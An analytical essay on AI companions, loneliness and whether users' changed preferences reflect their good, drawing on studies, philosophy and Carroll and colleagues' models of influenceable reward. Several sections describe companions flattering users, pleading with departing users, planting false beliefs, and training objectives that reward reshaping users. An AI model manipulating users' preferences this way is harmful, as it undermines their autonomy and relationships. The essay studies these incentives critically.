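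The evidence that loneliness leads to use is somewhat firmer than the evidence for the reverse. Folk told 404 Media that the results suggest a feedback loop, but he cautioned against calling it a spiral. Simple arithmetic supports his caution. If one unit more loneliness led to 0.1 units more use, and one unit more use led to 0.1 units more loneliness, one trip round the loop would add only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 units to the original increase in loneliness. The loop would matter more for someone whose habits and moods persist for months, since each would have longer to act on the other.

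*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares Reddit users before and after they started using AI companions with similar people who didn't, and adds interviews. Aalto University, which led the research, describes comfort at first and possible withdrawal from human relationships over the longer term. Matching makes the groups more alike, but it can miss differences between them, such as a recent breakup that a companion user never mentioned in their posts.

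*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria in *Psychology & Marketing*. The evidence is much weaker than the headline. The researchers found online comments from Replika users who had little time or desire left for friends. But in their two experiments, 167 and 350 university students only imagined talking to a chatbot, then answered questions about closeness and well-being. Those who imagined an emotionally intelligent chatbot gave answers that indicated better psychological but worse social well-being. The experiments didn't track real friendships, so they show what students expect of such chatbots.

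### The case for companions where company is scarce

Most people in the trials had somebody else to talk to, but a man who is housebound by illness and whose friends stopped visiting years ago may not. His realistic alternative to an AI companion is television, and in De Freitas's experiments a companion relieved loneliness more than YouTube did. Li's remedy worked on a campus full of new students who wanted to meet one another, and the housebound man has no similar group to meet. He also has little human contact for a companion to displace.

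A companion can be worth having even if it doesn't cure loneliness. People take painkillers for arthritis although the joint stays the same, and they don't usually judge a radio or a cat by whether it increases its owner's contact with other people. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger said "it's not nothing", although it wouldn't replace the richness of relationships.

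A companion may also help socially anxious people return to human company. They can say something awkward without being laughed at, then try again. A researcher who studies companion apps points out in To Vima that users can rehearse a difficult conversation by having the companion play their partner. In a South Korean study described in ICT Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users*, students who used a social chatbot several times a week became 15% less lonely and 18% less socially anxious over four weeks. The fall in anxiety is the more interesting result, because it is what we would expect if the chatbot served as practice. The student who called her companion a "trial run" and went on to make friends at college is an example of such practice working.

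The main danger is that relief can also sustain avoidance. If an anxious woman skips a party and talks to her companion instead, she feels better at once, and skipping the next party becomes easier. Rehearsing with the companion helps only if she eventually goes to a party. The people with the most to gain may also be more easily influenced, for better or worse. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that participants with a stronger desire to connect tended to see the chatbot as more human, and that those who saw it as more human reported greater effects on their relationships with family and friends.

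Housebound people could become more isolated without withdrawing from anyone, if others visit them less. A daughter might come less often, for example, because she knows her father has an AI companion to talk to.

None of this justifies applying the French result to him, because it is an average over adults who mostly had dinners with other people that they could skip. A better test would be to give AI companions to people with very little human contact, compare them with similar people who have only their usual television and radio, and count visits and outings as well as ask about loneliness. For anxious people, the test would need to continue after the companion was taken away, because their gains should last if the practice account is right.

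### Effects on people who don't use companions

When one person stays at home with an AI companion, somebody else may lose an evening's company. If enough people withdraw, even those who never use an AI companion will have fewer friends to call and fewer potential partners to meet.

Suppose that each of a woman's friends is free and willing to meet on a given evening with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If she has n friends and each has a probability w of having withdrawn completely, her chance of finding company is

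1 − (1 − 0.3 × (1 − w))ⁿ

| Number of friends | Chance of company, nobody withdraws | Chance of company, one in five withdraws | Share of sociable evenings lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 24% | 20% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 17% |
| 5 | 83% | 75% | 10% |
| 10 | 97% | 94% | 4% |

A person with ten friends barely notices when one becomes less available because of an AI companion, since someone else is usually free. A person with only one or two friends loses a large part of their social life through someone else's choice. They might then take up a companion themselves, which would make them less available to their own friends. Companions could also give shy people the confidence to go out, and everyone else would then gain potential friends.

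A trial that assigns individuals will miss most of the effect on the people they stop seeing. If a man in the French trial stays in with his chatbot instead of having dinner with a friend who isn't taking part, and the friend eats alone too, the researchers count one dinner alone when there were two. If the friend is in the comparison group, her dinner alone makes that group look more isolated, which hides part of the effect. The undercount is smaller when he misses a dinner for six, since the other five still eat together.

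The trials described here all assigned individuals, but two are relevant to parts of the argument. Li's experiment shows that a randomly chosen classmate can noticeably reduce someone's loneliness, so a student who texts a chatbot instead may be depriving another student of that benefit. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, participants who asked people for help instead of AI presumably gave those people some contact too. Neither experiment measured effects on people outside it.

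The national effect is probably small now. About 4% of American adults told Pew that they used chatbots for companionship. Even if all of them stopped seeing people, which is far from what the evidence suggests, the woman with two friends would lose only about 3% of her sociable evenings. The effect could be much larger in a school year or an online community where many people use companions. Researchers could test for this by offering companions to most students in some halls of residence and only a few in others, then comparing the social lives of students who received no offer across the two groups of halls.

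## When a changed preference is a worse guide to a person's good

Suppose that someone does come to prefer an AI companion to other people. That alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong, because people's tastes change all the time and usually do them no harm. To object to the change, we need a reason to think that the new preference is a worse guide to the person's good than the old one. Philosophers have proposed several tests, which give different answers in these four cases:

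- A man finds opera dull until his new partner starts taking him every month. After a year he loves it and buys his own tickets.
- A widower talks to an AI companion every evening. He is content and turns down most invitations.
- A girl of 16 has never dated. She has had an AI boyfriend for a year and sees no point in a human one.
- A woman has left two violent partners. She now has an AI partner and doesn't want another man in her life.

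### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster uses him in *Sour grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, to criticise the utilitarian idea that we should judge social choices by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive.

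Elster does not condemn every adjustment to circumstances. A Buddhist may deliberately train herself to want less, which Elster calls character planning. The fox, however, does not choose to change his mind. In a preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes*, Richard Holton describes the change as the work of a blind mechanism behind the fox's back. Holton also explains why satisfying such wants is a poor aim. If people adapted completely to whatever they got, every option would satisfy them, so the aim would give no guidance. A company that relies on satisfaction surveys could face this problem. If its users would grow equally fond of a flattering companion and one that nags them to call their families, the company can't use the surveys to decide which to build.

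The fable of the fox and the grapes fits only some companion users, such as a lonely man who decides that friends are overrated because he has none. It doesn't fit a sociable man who drifts towards a companion because it is more fun, since he could still see his friends.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences that others dismiss as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing, and that we should look at how the person appraises them. For example, a man too short for professional basketball may come to love coaching without deceiving himself. In a later reply, *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), Bruckner added that people should reflect on both what they want and how they came to want it.

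Bruckner is right that adjusting to one's options is often sensible. If we discounted every preference adjusted in this way, few would be left. But the fox could reflect for an hour and still conclude that the grapes are sour. A better check is to make the missing option available and see whether the person enjoys it. If a friendly new neighbour starts visiting the widower and he enjoys her visits, his earlier indifference to company was probably sour grapes, whereas if he finds them tiring, it probably wasn't.

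### Wanting to want it

Someone can also want an AI companion and wish they didn't. Harry Frankfurt built a theory of free will on such conflicts in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, summarised in Pomona College course notes. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move one to act. Frankfurt's example of a second-order desire without a second-order volition is a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving, so as to understand them, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

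Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want to act on that desire. The wanton addict has never considered which of his desires he wants to act on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. AI companions have users like each of them. The contented widower resembles the willing addict. In their paper on socioaffective alignment, Kirk and colleagues quote a blogger who resembles the unwilling one. The blogger fell in love with an AI character, preferred its conversation to that of almost anyone, and felt "emotionally hijacked".

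If a user wishes they didn't want the companion, that is good evidence against giving their preference for it much weight. A user's approval of the preference is weaker evidence in its favour. Frankfurt was writing about freedom and responsibility, and his conclusion that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will doesn't imply that the drug is good for him.

Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, raises a further difficulty with the example of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the state conditions people to like the lives it assigns them. These people might have the desires they want to have, yet we would hesitate to call them free. An AI companion could similarly shape both a user's habit and the user's opinion of it.

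Watson also points out that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority. Suppose a man enjoys his AI companion but wishes he didn't, because his friends laugh at him. If he has absorbed their prejudice, his enjoyment could be a better guide to his good than his wish.

### How the preference came about

Watson's objection is a reason to look at a preference's history as well as what the person thinks of it now. In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. He added that the lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and that the person's reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

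These conditions would exclude the conditioned citizens of Huxley's novel, but it is hard to say what they imply about someone fond of a companion. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that emotional closeness impairs judgment and makes people more willing to take advice. A user in love with a companion may therefore be poorly placed to judge how she came to love it. But the same is true of people in love with humans, and we don't usually conclude that their love isn't their own.

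Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, offers a narrower test based on covert influence, which is influence that the person is necessarily unaware of. An advertisement might make someone want ice cream through an unconscious association that would seem ridiculous if spelled out. Colburn argues that people have not decided for themselves on preferences formed this way. Some flattery seems to work like this, since people in the experiments by Cheng and her colleagues often thought the sycophantic chatbot was objective. But other users know that their companion flatters them and enjoy it anyway.

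Bruckner replies that covert influence doesn't show that anything is wrong with the resulting preference. A woman might learn about the advertisement and still want ice cream because she likes the taste, so the cause that started a preference may not be what sustains it. Bruckner thinks Colburn might accept a further condition, that the person would reject the preference on learning where it came from. This would make the test more practical, because researchers could explain to users how developers shaped their companion's manner and then see who changes their mind.

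*Beyond History* discusses the philosopher Alfred Mele's argument that full autonomy also requires people to be autonomous in continuing to hold their attitudes. A man may choose a companion freely and later keep it only because it pleads whenever he tries to leave. His continued use is then no longer good evidence of what he wants.

### Friendship as a good in itself

On objective accounts of well-being, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Human friendship is an obvious candidate. Aristotle wrote that nobody would choose to live without friends, even with every other good. He thought that friends wish each other well for the other's sake, and that each knows the other does. As far as anyone knows, a chatbot can't wish its user well in this way, however much the user enjoys the conversation.

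*Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) distinguishes Elster's complaint, that adaptive preferences aren't autonomous, from the objections of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen. Nussbaum and Sen focus on capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and worry that deprived people may learn to be satisfied with very little. The young woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* who thought she could now accept a loveless arranged marriage may be an example. If she is content, a preference-based theory gives little ground for criticism, but Nussbaum would still ask what she is able to do with her life.

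Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes affiliation, the ability to live with and care about others. Because the list covers what people should be able to do, a widower who could join his neighbours for lunch but stays at home hasn't lost a capability, though a girl who never learns to get along with a partner may lack one. Valuing friendship doesn't mean that everyone needs romance, and someone with good friends and an AI partner may have as much human friendship as a contented single person.

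The usual objection to such accounts is paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. An objective account can overrule even a well-informed adult's judgment about her own good. The woman who left violent men may find this especially galling, because former partners may have told her that she didn't know what was good for her.

But a judgment about what is good for someone does not by itself justify interference. I can think my neighbour's job is bad for him without having the right to get him fired. The charge of paternalism is strong against a law that would ban AI partners for adults, but much weaker against a company that decides not to make its companion plead with departing users, because the company has to choose some design and this one leaves the user freer. The charge also has less force when the user is 16, since adults routinely limit teenagers'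 choices for their own good.

### Choices that nobody can judge in advance

L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a problem for anyone who hopes to settle the matter by asking people what they want. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they couldn't have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Paul also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, but they judge it by tastes that changed when they became vampires, and nobody can know beforehand what it is like.

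The girl with the AI boyfriend is in this position. She can't yet know what a human relationship would be like for her, and having one may change what she wants. Her elders recommend it, but, as with the vampires, they may do so because the experience changed what they want. The AI boyfriend may suit the person she has become, and she might still have been better off becoming someone else.

Paul suggests that people can make such choices by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like. That question seems more useful to the girl than a forecast of her happiness. She can also learn something about what to expect from how other people's lives went, including their sleep, friendships and health. Dating is also easier to try than parenthood, because she can stop if it disappoints her.

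### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the tests to all four people. "Passes" means the test gives no reason to discount the new preference. The last row is based on Paul's point that people may not know what the alternative is like.

| Test | Opera lover | Widower | Girl of 16 | Woman who left violent partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sour grapes | Passes | Fails if he dismisses company because he can't get it | Fails if she dismisses dating because she expects rejection | Passes if she is responding to what happened to her |
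| Higher-order endorsement | Passes | Passes | Unclear, as she may never have thought about it | Passes |
| History | Passes | Depends on how the companion keeps him | Doubtful, as she may not notice how it influences her | Passes for leaving, unclear for the AI partner |
| Friendship as a good in itself | Passes | Fails if he has no other friends | Fails if she is losing friends too | Fails if she has no friends, though leaving was a gain |
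| Knowledge of the alternative | Passes | Passes, after a long marriage | Fails | Partial, as she knows only violent partners |

The opera lover passes every test, even though his partner set out to change his taste. He could see what his partner was doing, could have stopped going to the opera, and lost nothing important.

The conflict is sharpest for the widower. He wants the companion, is glad that he wants it, and knows from a long marriage what human love is like. If he also has no friends, the objective account implies that he is missing something, and it may be right. Other people could respond by inviting him to lunch, but his lack of friends is a poor reason to take his companion away. He should probably decide for himself, unless there are signs that he devalues human company only because he can't have it, or that the companion has pressured him.

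Several tests cast doubt on the girl's preference, but none shows that it is mistaken. She may not want to date, like many 16-year-olds. But her preference rests on so little experience that neither she nor anyone else can learn much from it. She would benefit more from further experience than from an argument about AI.

The woman's case shows that an older preference isn't always the better guide. Her earlier wish for a human partner may have led her back to men who hurt her. Her new preference is based on real evidence, but two violent men are a small and unrepresentative sample of possible partners, so her reason to avoid everyone is weaker than her excellent reason to avoid men like them. Even so, the AI partner may be a good choice for now, because it can't hit her and she can delete it.

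### Does approval-seeking design undermine a preference?

Critics of companions often suggest that users' fondness for them shouldn't count because companies manufactured it. Stated fully, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers adjust companions towards whatever wins users' approval.
2. Using such a companion makes people prefer it more.
3. The adjustment rewards approval whether or not the companion is good for the user.
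4. A preference is a guide to someone's good only if the process that produced it was sensitive to that good, or if the person would keep the preference after learning how it arose.
5. Users would not keep this preference if they learned how it arose.
6. So users' preference for companions lacks authority, meaning that nobody should treat it as a guide to what is good for them.

Premise 1 describes feedback training fairly well, although developers now also train against flattery. Premise 2 has some support from the month-long trial by Kirk and her colleagues. Warm models left people modestly more interested in AI companionship than cold ones did. However, the researchers set the warmth directly instead of training the models for approval.

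Premise 3 is too strong if it means that approval is unrelated to a user's good. A lonely person, for example, may approve of comfort because it helps. But approval can be a poor sign of benefit. People in the same trial preferred the warm models but were no healthier for using them.

Premise 4 is the weakest. A preference can have a bad origin and still be right, as when a boy takes up the violin to impress a girl and discovers that he loves music. If a preference's origin has nothing to do with a person's good, the preference is weaker evidence of what is good for them, but it isn't evidence of harm.

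Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose a companion is good for half of the people who try it. If 80% of those it suits come to prefer it, but only 20% of the others do, then someone who prefers it has an 80% chance of being a person it suits:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

Now suppose that the developer makes it so appealing that 70% of the people it doesn't suit come to prefer it too. The chance falls to about 53%:

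0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.53

The preference is now barely more informative than a coin toss, but it still isn't evidence against the companion. To find out whom the companion suits, we would have to look at other things, such as whether users sleep well, see their friends and can stop using it when they want to.

Premise 5 is largely untested, and users surely differ. Some would feel cheated to learn that training had rewarded their companion for agreeing with them. Others already know and don't mind, just as people enjoy films they know a studio tested on audiences. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than 6. If people come to prefer a design almost as easily when it doesn't suit them as when it does, their preference is weak evidence about whether the design is good for them, and a company can't cite that preference as proof that it is helping them.

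One objection is that the same reasoning would discredit the preference for human partners. Films teach people what love should look like, families reward some matches and punish others, and dating apps have commercial reasons to keep people swiping. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work and care, and how readily they obey or stand up for themselves. If these influences have taught a woman to want a husband who takes charge, it seems arbitrary to call that wish authentic and her fondness for an AI partner manufactured.

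The objection succeeds against anyone who assumes that preferences were free of influence before AI. But a woman's mother, her friends and the novels she reads may influence her in conflicting ways, and she can use one to criticise another. A companion can adapt to her alone, every day, and she may come to rely on it even when thinking about its influence on her. A human partner also has his own needs, so life with him regularly tests her ideas about what she wants. These differences disappear when a family controls everyone its daughter meets, and her preference for a human husband then deserves as much suspicion as a preference for a companion, as do preferences shaped by dating apps that exploit their users.

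### What counts as legitimate influence

AI researchers have tried to turn these ideas into standards for systems that can't avoid changing people. In 2022 Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argued that recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, can change users' preferences while learning them, and can improve their own predictions by making users more predictable. They accepted that systems may change some preferences, because people welcome some changes. A man who wants to become an opera lover, for example, may be grateful for a service that helps him do it. They therefore argued that designers need to know people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. Meta-preferences are close to Frankfurt's second-order desires, and Watson's objection applies to them too, since a system that can change preferences may also change meta-preferences.

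Kanwal and Tran use "meta-preference" more broadly, for limits on how a system may change a person. They propose five:

- It should not set someone's immediate wants against their goals, identity or values.
- The person should endorse the outcome on reflection.
- The system should not shift preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

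The limit on false beliefs is probably the easiest to apply to companions. If a companion falsely tells a user that his friends don't care about him, any preference he forms as a result is based on a mistake. The same is true of a preference based on the belief that the companion suffers when he logs off.

The endorsement requirement is less reliable, because Kanwal and Tran judge it by the preferences the person ends up with. The more completely a system changes someone's preferences, the more easily the change will meet this requirement. They treat the five requirements as a package, so the limits on speed and on false beliefs might rule out some changes that endorsement wrongly allows.

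Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that a comparison with no intervention is not enough when people's existing preferences involve harm, such as addiction or violence. For example, the woman who kept returning to violent men would not have benefited from an AI system that left her preferences unchanged.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Franklin and Ashton go further and argue that preferences are the wrong foundation. People construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, and a ranking of options leaves much of this out. They propose instead that an AI system should meet standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on. A companion's role is hard to decide. A good therapist hopes that clients will eventually manage without therapy, but a novelist can be good without hoping that readers will stop reading.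 A company that advertises its companion as a friend who helps with loneliness has invited the therapist's stricter standard, so it can't fairly ask us to judge the product as entertainment when users stop seeing people.

Nora Ammann's 2023 essays on the "value change problem" describe two opposite dangers. An AI system may change people's values illegitimately, by bypassing their ability to decide what to care about. It may also prevent legitimate change, for example by holding people to a simplified version of what they already value. The second danger is easy to overlook in a companion that appears to respect its user's wishes. The girl of 16 might have changed her mind about dating after an awkward conversation with a boy in her class, but an AI boyfriend that keeps giving her what she wanted at 15 may leave her little reason to have that conversation.

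## Choosing an objective when the system changes what people want

A developer training an AI companion has to specify what the training should maximize. If using the companion changes what people want, "whatever the user prefers" can mean different things at different times. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and help her order fast food, so the assistant has to follow either her earlier preference or her later one.

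If the developer trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, it may instead soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy when she isn't worried. She ends up content, but this outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request.

### A model in which preferences can change

AI researchers often describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The reward function never changes. That is reasonable for chess, where the definition of winning is fixed, but not for a person whose tastes depend on what the system does.

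Carroll and colleagues therefore add the user's cognitive state, written θ (theta). It covers everything about a person that affects how they evaluate events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world:

probability of (next situation, next θ), given (situation, θ, action)

The same event can now have several scores, one from each state the user might be in, and nothing in the model determines which score to use.

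Suppose Bob gives a score of 10 to being left alone and −100 to being shown conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores being shown them at 100 and not being shown them at −100. If the system stops showing them, his original preferences return. No policy is best by both sets of scores, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

They then change the story but keep the numbers. Diana is slumped on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Most people would probably want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so a formula that uses only the scores must treat them alike.

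To tell whether an AI system influenced someone, we compare what happened with the inaction baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed without the system. In the model, this baseline is the probability of each possible sequence of cognitive states under a policy of always doing nothing. A policy influences the user if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the user.

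This definition doesn't require intent. If every top-scoring policy for a companion changes people, the incentive to change them exists even when the change is only a side effect of amusing them.

### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The first three add up scores for every step and differ only in whose scores they use. With θ_t for the user's state at step t, θ_0 for the state at the start and θ_H for the state at the end, they are:

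real-time reward = sum of R_θt over all steps

final reward = sum of R_θH over all steps

initial reward = sum of R_θ0 over all steps

| Objective | What it maximizes | Why it appeals | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Each step's score by the user's preferences at that step | The person living through a moment judges it | Pays for making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | All steps' scores by the user's preferences at the end | Hindsight is often wiser | Ignores every earlier objection |
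| Initial reward | All steps' scores by the user's preferences at the start | Gives no credit for winning the user over | Can lock in old preferences, and can still change them |
| Natural shifts reward | Scores by the preferences the user would have had under the inaction baseline | Allows for ordinary growth | Gives no credit for helping people grow in other ways |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only among policies that leave preferences on the inaction baseline | Forbids influence outright | Forbids welcome influence too |
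| Myopic reward | The next step's score only | Removes any reason to plan for later preferences | Some harmful influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | Scores by one chosen set of preferences | Works well if the choice is right | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every reachable set of preferences rates at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | No version of the user is worse off by their own scores | May permit nothing except inaction |

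The last name is short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability. "Reachable" means that some policy could bring the user into that state.

Developers already make this choice implicitly when they pick a training method. A recommender system that uses reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time comes close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Training on human feedback is harder to classify. It resembles final reward if each word of a reply counts as a step, because the rater judges the reply after reading all of it, including any flattery. It looks more like myopic reward if the whole reply is a single step. Carroll and colleagues present these as loose correspondences that depend on several idealized assumptions.

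They also prove that picking any one objective turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process, if the description of each situation includes the history so far. Standard methods can then, in principle, search for the best policy, but they don't determine which objective the developer should pick.

### Five sessions with a companion

Suppose that a company can offer a user one of three things each evening for five evenings: no companion, a supportive one that also encourages her to see friends, or an absorbing one that flatters her and keeps her talking. She starts in state N, as a new user. An absorbing session moves her to state C, in which she has adapted to the companion, and nothing moves her back. These are her scores for one session:

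| User's state | No companion | Supportive | Absorbing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New (N) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Adapted (C) | 0 | 2 | 8 |

A new user finds the absorbing companion cloying. Once she has adapted to it, she finds an evening without it empty and the supportive companion rather dull. Under the inaction baseline, she would stay in N.

If each session is scored by her preferences at the time, the absorbing companion gets 1 for the first session and 8 for each of the other four, or 33 in total. The supportive companion gets 4 for each of the five sessions, or 20 in total. A company maximizing real-time reward would therefore provide the absorbing companion throughout, although she dislikes it at first.

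Scoring by final preferences widens the gap. After five absorbing sessions she is in C and gives all five an 8, including the first, which she disliked at the time, for a total of 40. After five supportive sessions she is still in N and the total is 20.

Scoring by initial preferences reverses the result, with 20 for support and 5 for absorption. The company would keep her on the supportive companion, and she would never learn what the alternative was like.

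Comparing totals in this way assumes that a score of 8 from the adapted user means twice as much as a 4 from the new one. That is doubtful, because adapting may just make people give higher scores. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which this assumption leads to an absurd result. A person starts in a state where they score inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence moves them to a second state, where they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. In both states, the person would rather be left alone. But over five steps, real-time reward is highest if the system influences the person four times and stops only at the last step, for a total of 85, compared with 25 if it never influences them.

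Users who understood the scoring could also exploit it. A new user who wanted to stay as she is could score absorption at −100, and her adapted self could respond with 1,000. There is no natural limit to how far either could exaggerate. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

### Long horizons make influence pay

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every policy that maximizes real-time reward changes the user if the horizon (the number of steps over which the system adds up reward) is long enough. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many situations, that events are predictable, and that the user has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first after entering the second. It also assumes that some policy earns a higher long-run average reward in the second state than any policy can earn while the user stays in the first.

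This happens because changing someone lowers the reward once but raises it at every later step. Over H sessions, the absorbing companion earns 1 + 8(H − 1) and the supportive one earns 4H. The supportive companion is ahead 4 to 1 after one session, but the absorbing one is ahead 9 to 8 after two.

A larger initial loss or a smaller later gain only delays the point at which absorption comes out ahead. If the new user scored the first absorbing session at −100, that point would be the 28th session. If the adapted user scored later sessions at 4.1 instead of 8, barely more than a new user gets from support, it would be the 32nd. Someone who uses a companion every evening would reach either point in about a month.

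The theorem does not show that every companion will try to change its users. Its condition fails if adapted users end up less satisfied than supported ones, as some people with a compulsive habit probably do. The theorem also describes the optimal policy, which real training may not find. People can often change back, but that doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to change them. For example, Bob recovers as soon as the system leaves him alone, but over three or more steps, real-time reward is highest if the system never leaves him alone.

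The result complicates the popular recommendation that alignment should take account of how AI changes people over time. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call for this "long-horizon alignment" in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, and share Kirk and colleagues' concern about training on momentary ratings. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) likewise objects that current training ignores preferences getting worse over long periods.

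If a company adds up satisfaction ratings over a year instead of a day, the system has more time to raise its score by changing the people who give the ratings. Denton and colleagues avoid this problem in principle because they want developers to aim for well-being, including relationships and a sense of agency, and not just for approval over a longer period. In practice, it is difficult to measure well-being without relying on what users think of the companion after it has changed them.

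### Short horizons are not a cure

Optimizing the system only for the next step works in the five-session example, because a new user prefers support to absorption in any single session. It fails when influencing the user brings an immediate reward.

Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to illustrate why a system's time horizon matters. A misleading headline gets more clicks than a good article today, but readers become disillusioned and click less later. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon can detect the later loss and avoid it. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. An AI companion's most flattering reply could similarly earn a high rating now but reduce trust later.

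Lengthening a system's planning horizon can affect how it influences people in three ways. It makes more elaborate influence possible, since a system can't carry out a ten-step plan if it looks only five steps ahead. It gives the benefits of influence more time to outweigh the drawbacks. But it also makes the system account for delayed drawbacks that a short horizon leaves out. Which effect is largest depends on the kind of influence, so a longer horizon could stop a companion from using simple flattery and also lead it to discover how to form a habit in its user.

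No simple rule connects the length of the horizon to whether influence is worthwhile. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence is worthwhile for horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones. In another, it is worthwhile exactly when the number of steps is odd. These cases are contrived, but they rule out any general guarantee that a particular horizon is safe.

A system can also have a long horizon without appearing to. Suppose a company trains a model to predict, for each possible reply, the chance that the user will still be subscribing in six months. The companion always sends the reply with the highest predicted chance. It chooses one reply at a time without planning ahead, so it looks myopic. But the model learned from the histories of real users, which include any effects the replies had on their preferences. If replies that foster attachment keep users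 subscribed, the model will score those replies highly.

The company then collects data from the new companion, retrains the predictor and repeats the process. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, these rounds lead to the same policy as explicit long-term planning. In practice, predictions are noisier and users change for other reasons, so a company may never reach that policy. Still, an auditor testing whether a system is myopic has to check what it predicts as well as how many steps it plans.

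### Parfit's poet

Initial reward looks safer than myopia because a system can't raise its score by changing the scorer, but the system can still have an incentive to change the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he will hate being a poet if he becomes one.

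An assistant that optimizes for Derek's initial preferences should turn him into a poet and keep him one. He would rate his life at −10 every day, but those ratings would not count, because the objective leaves out changes in his preferences and therefore the misery they cause. Natural shifts reward gives the same answer, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Myopic reward does too, because the result at each step matches what he wanted just before.

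Optimizing for final reward produces the strangest plan. The assistant makes Derek write poetry until the last step and then lets him stop, so that his ambition returns and the version of him who admires poets makes the final evaluation.

A companion could do something similar even when it is meant to help. A shy student might ask it to push her into a busy social life, then find parties exhausting and wish she had her quiet evenings back. If it scores every outcome by her original request, it will keep pushing her to socialize.

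Initial preferences can also be bad. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot then encourages those ways of thinking, which he might otherwise have come to question. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because the chatbot will have kept them from changing.

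Which preferences count as initial also depends on when the company first records them. If it does so after a user has spent a year with an absorbing companion, her initial state is C, and absorption beats support 40 to 10.

### Requiring both states to agree

ParetoUD gives both the new user and the adapted one a veto. It extends the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposed rule that people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it.

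In the example, both states must rate the five sessions at least as high as five evenings without a companion. That means at least 15 by the new user's scores and at least 0 by the adapted user's. The adapted user objects to nothing on offer. The new user scores k absorbing sessions and 5 − k supportive ones at

k + 4 × (5 − k) = 20 − 3k

The rule permits at most one absorbing session, since the total of 17 with one session passes but a second lowers it to 14, which fails.

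That one session could still do a lot of harm. If it comes first, the user spends the remaining four evenings in C, with a supportive companion that she now scores at 2. By her preferences at the time of each session, the five sessions are worth 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, compared with 15 if she had never had a companion. The rule doesn't count this loss because it scores all five evenings by the preferences of each version of her, including evenings that the other version lived through. The adapted user gives the first session an 8, although she was not yet adapted when she had it.

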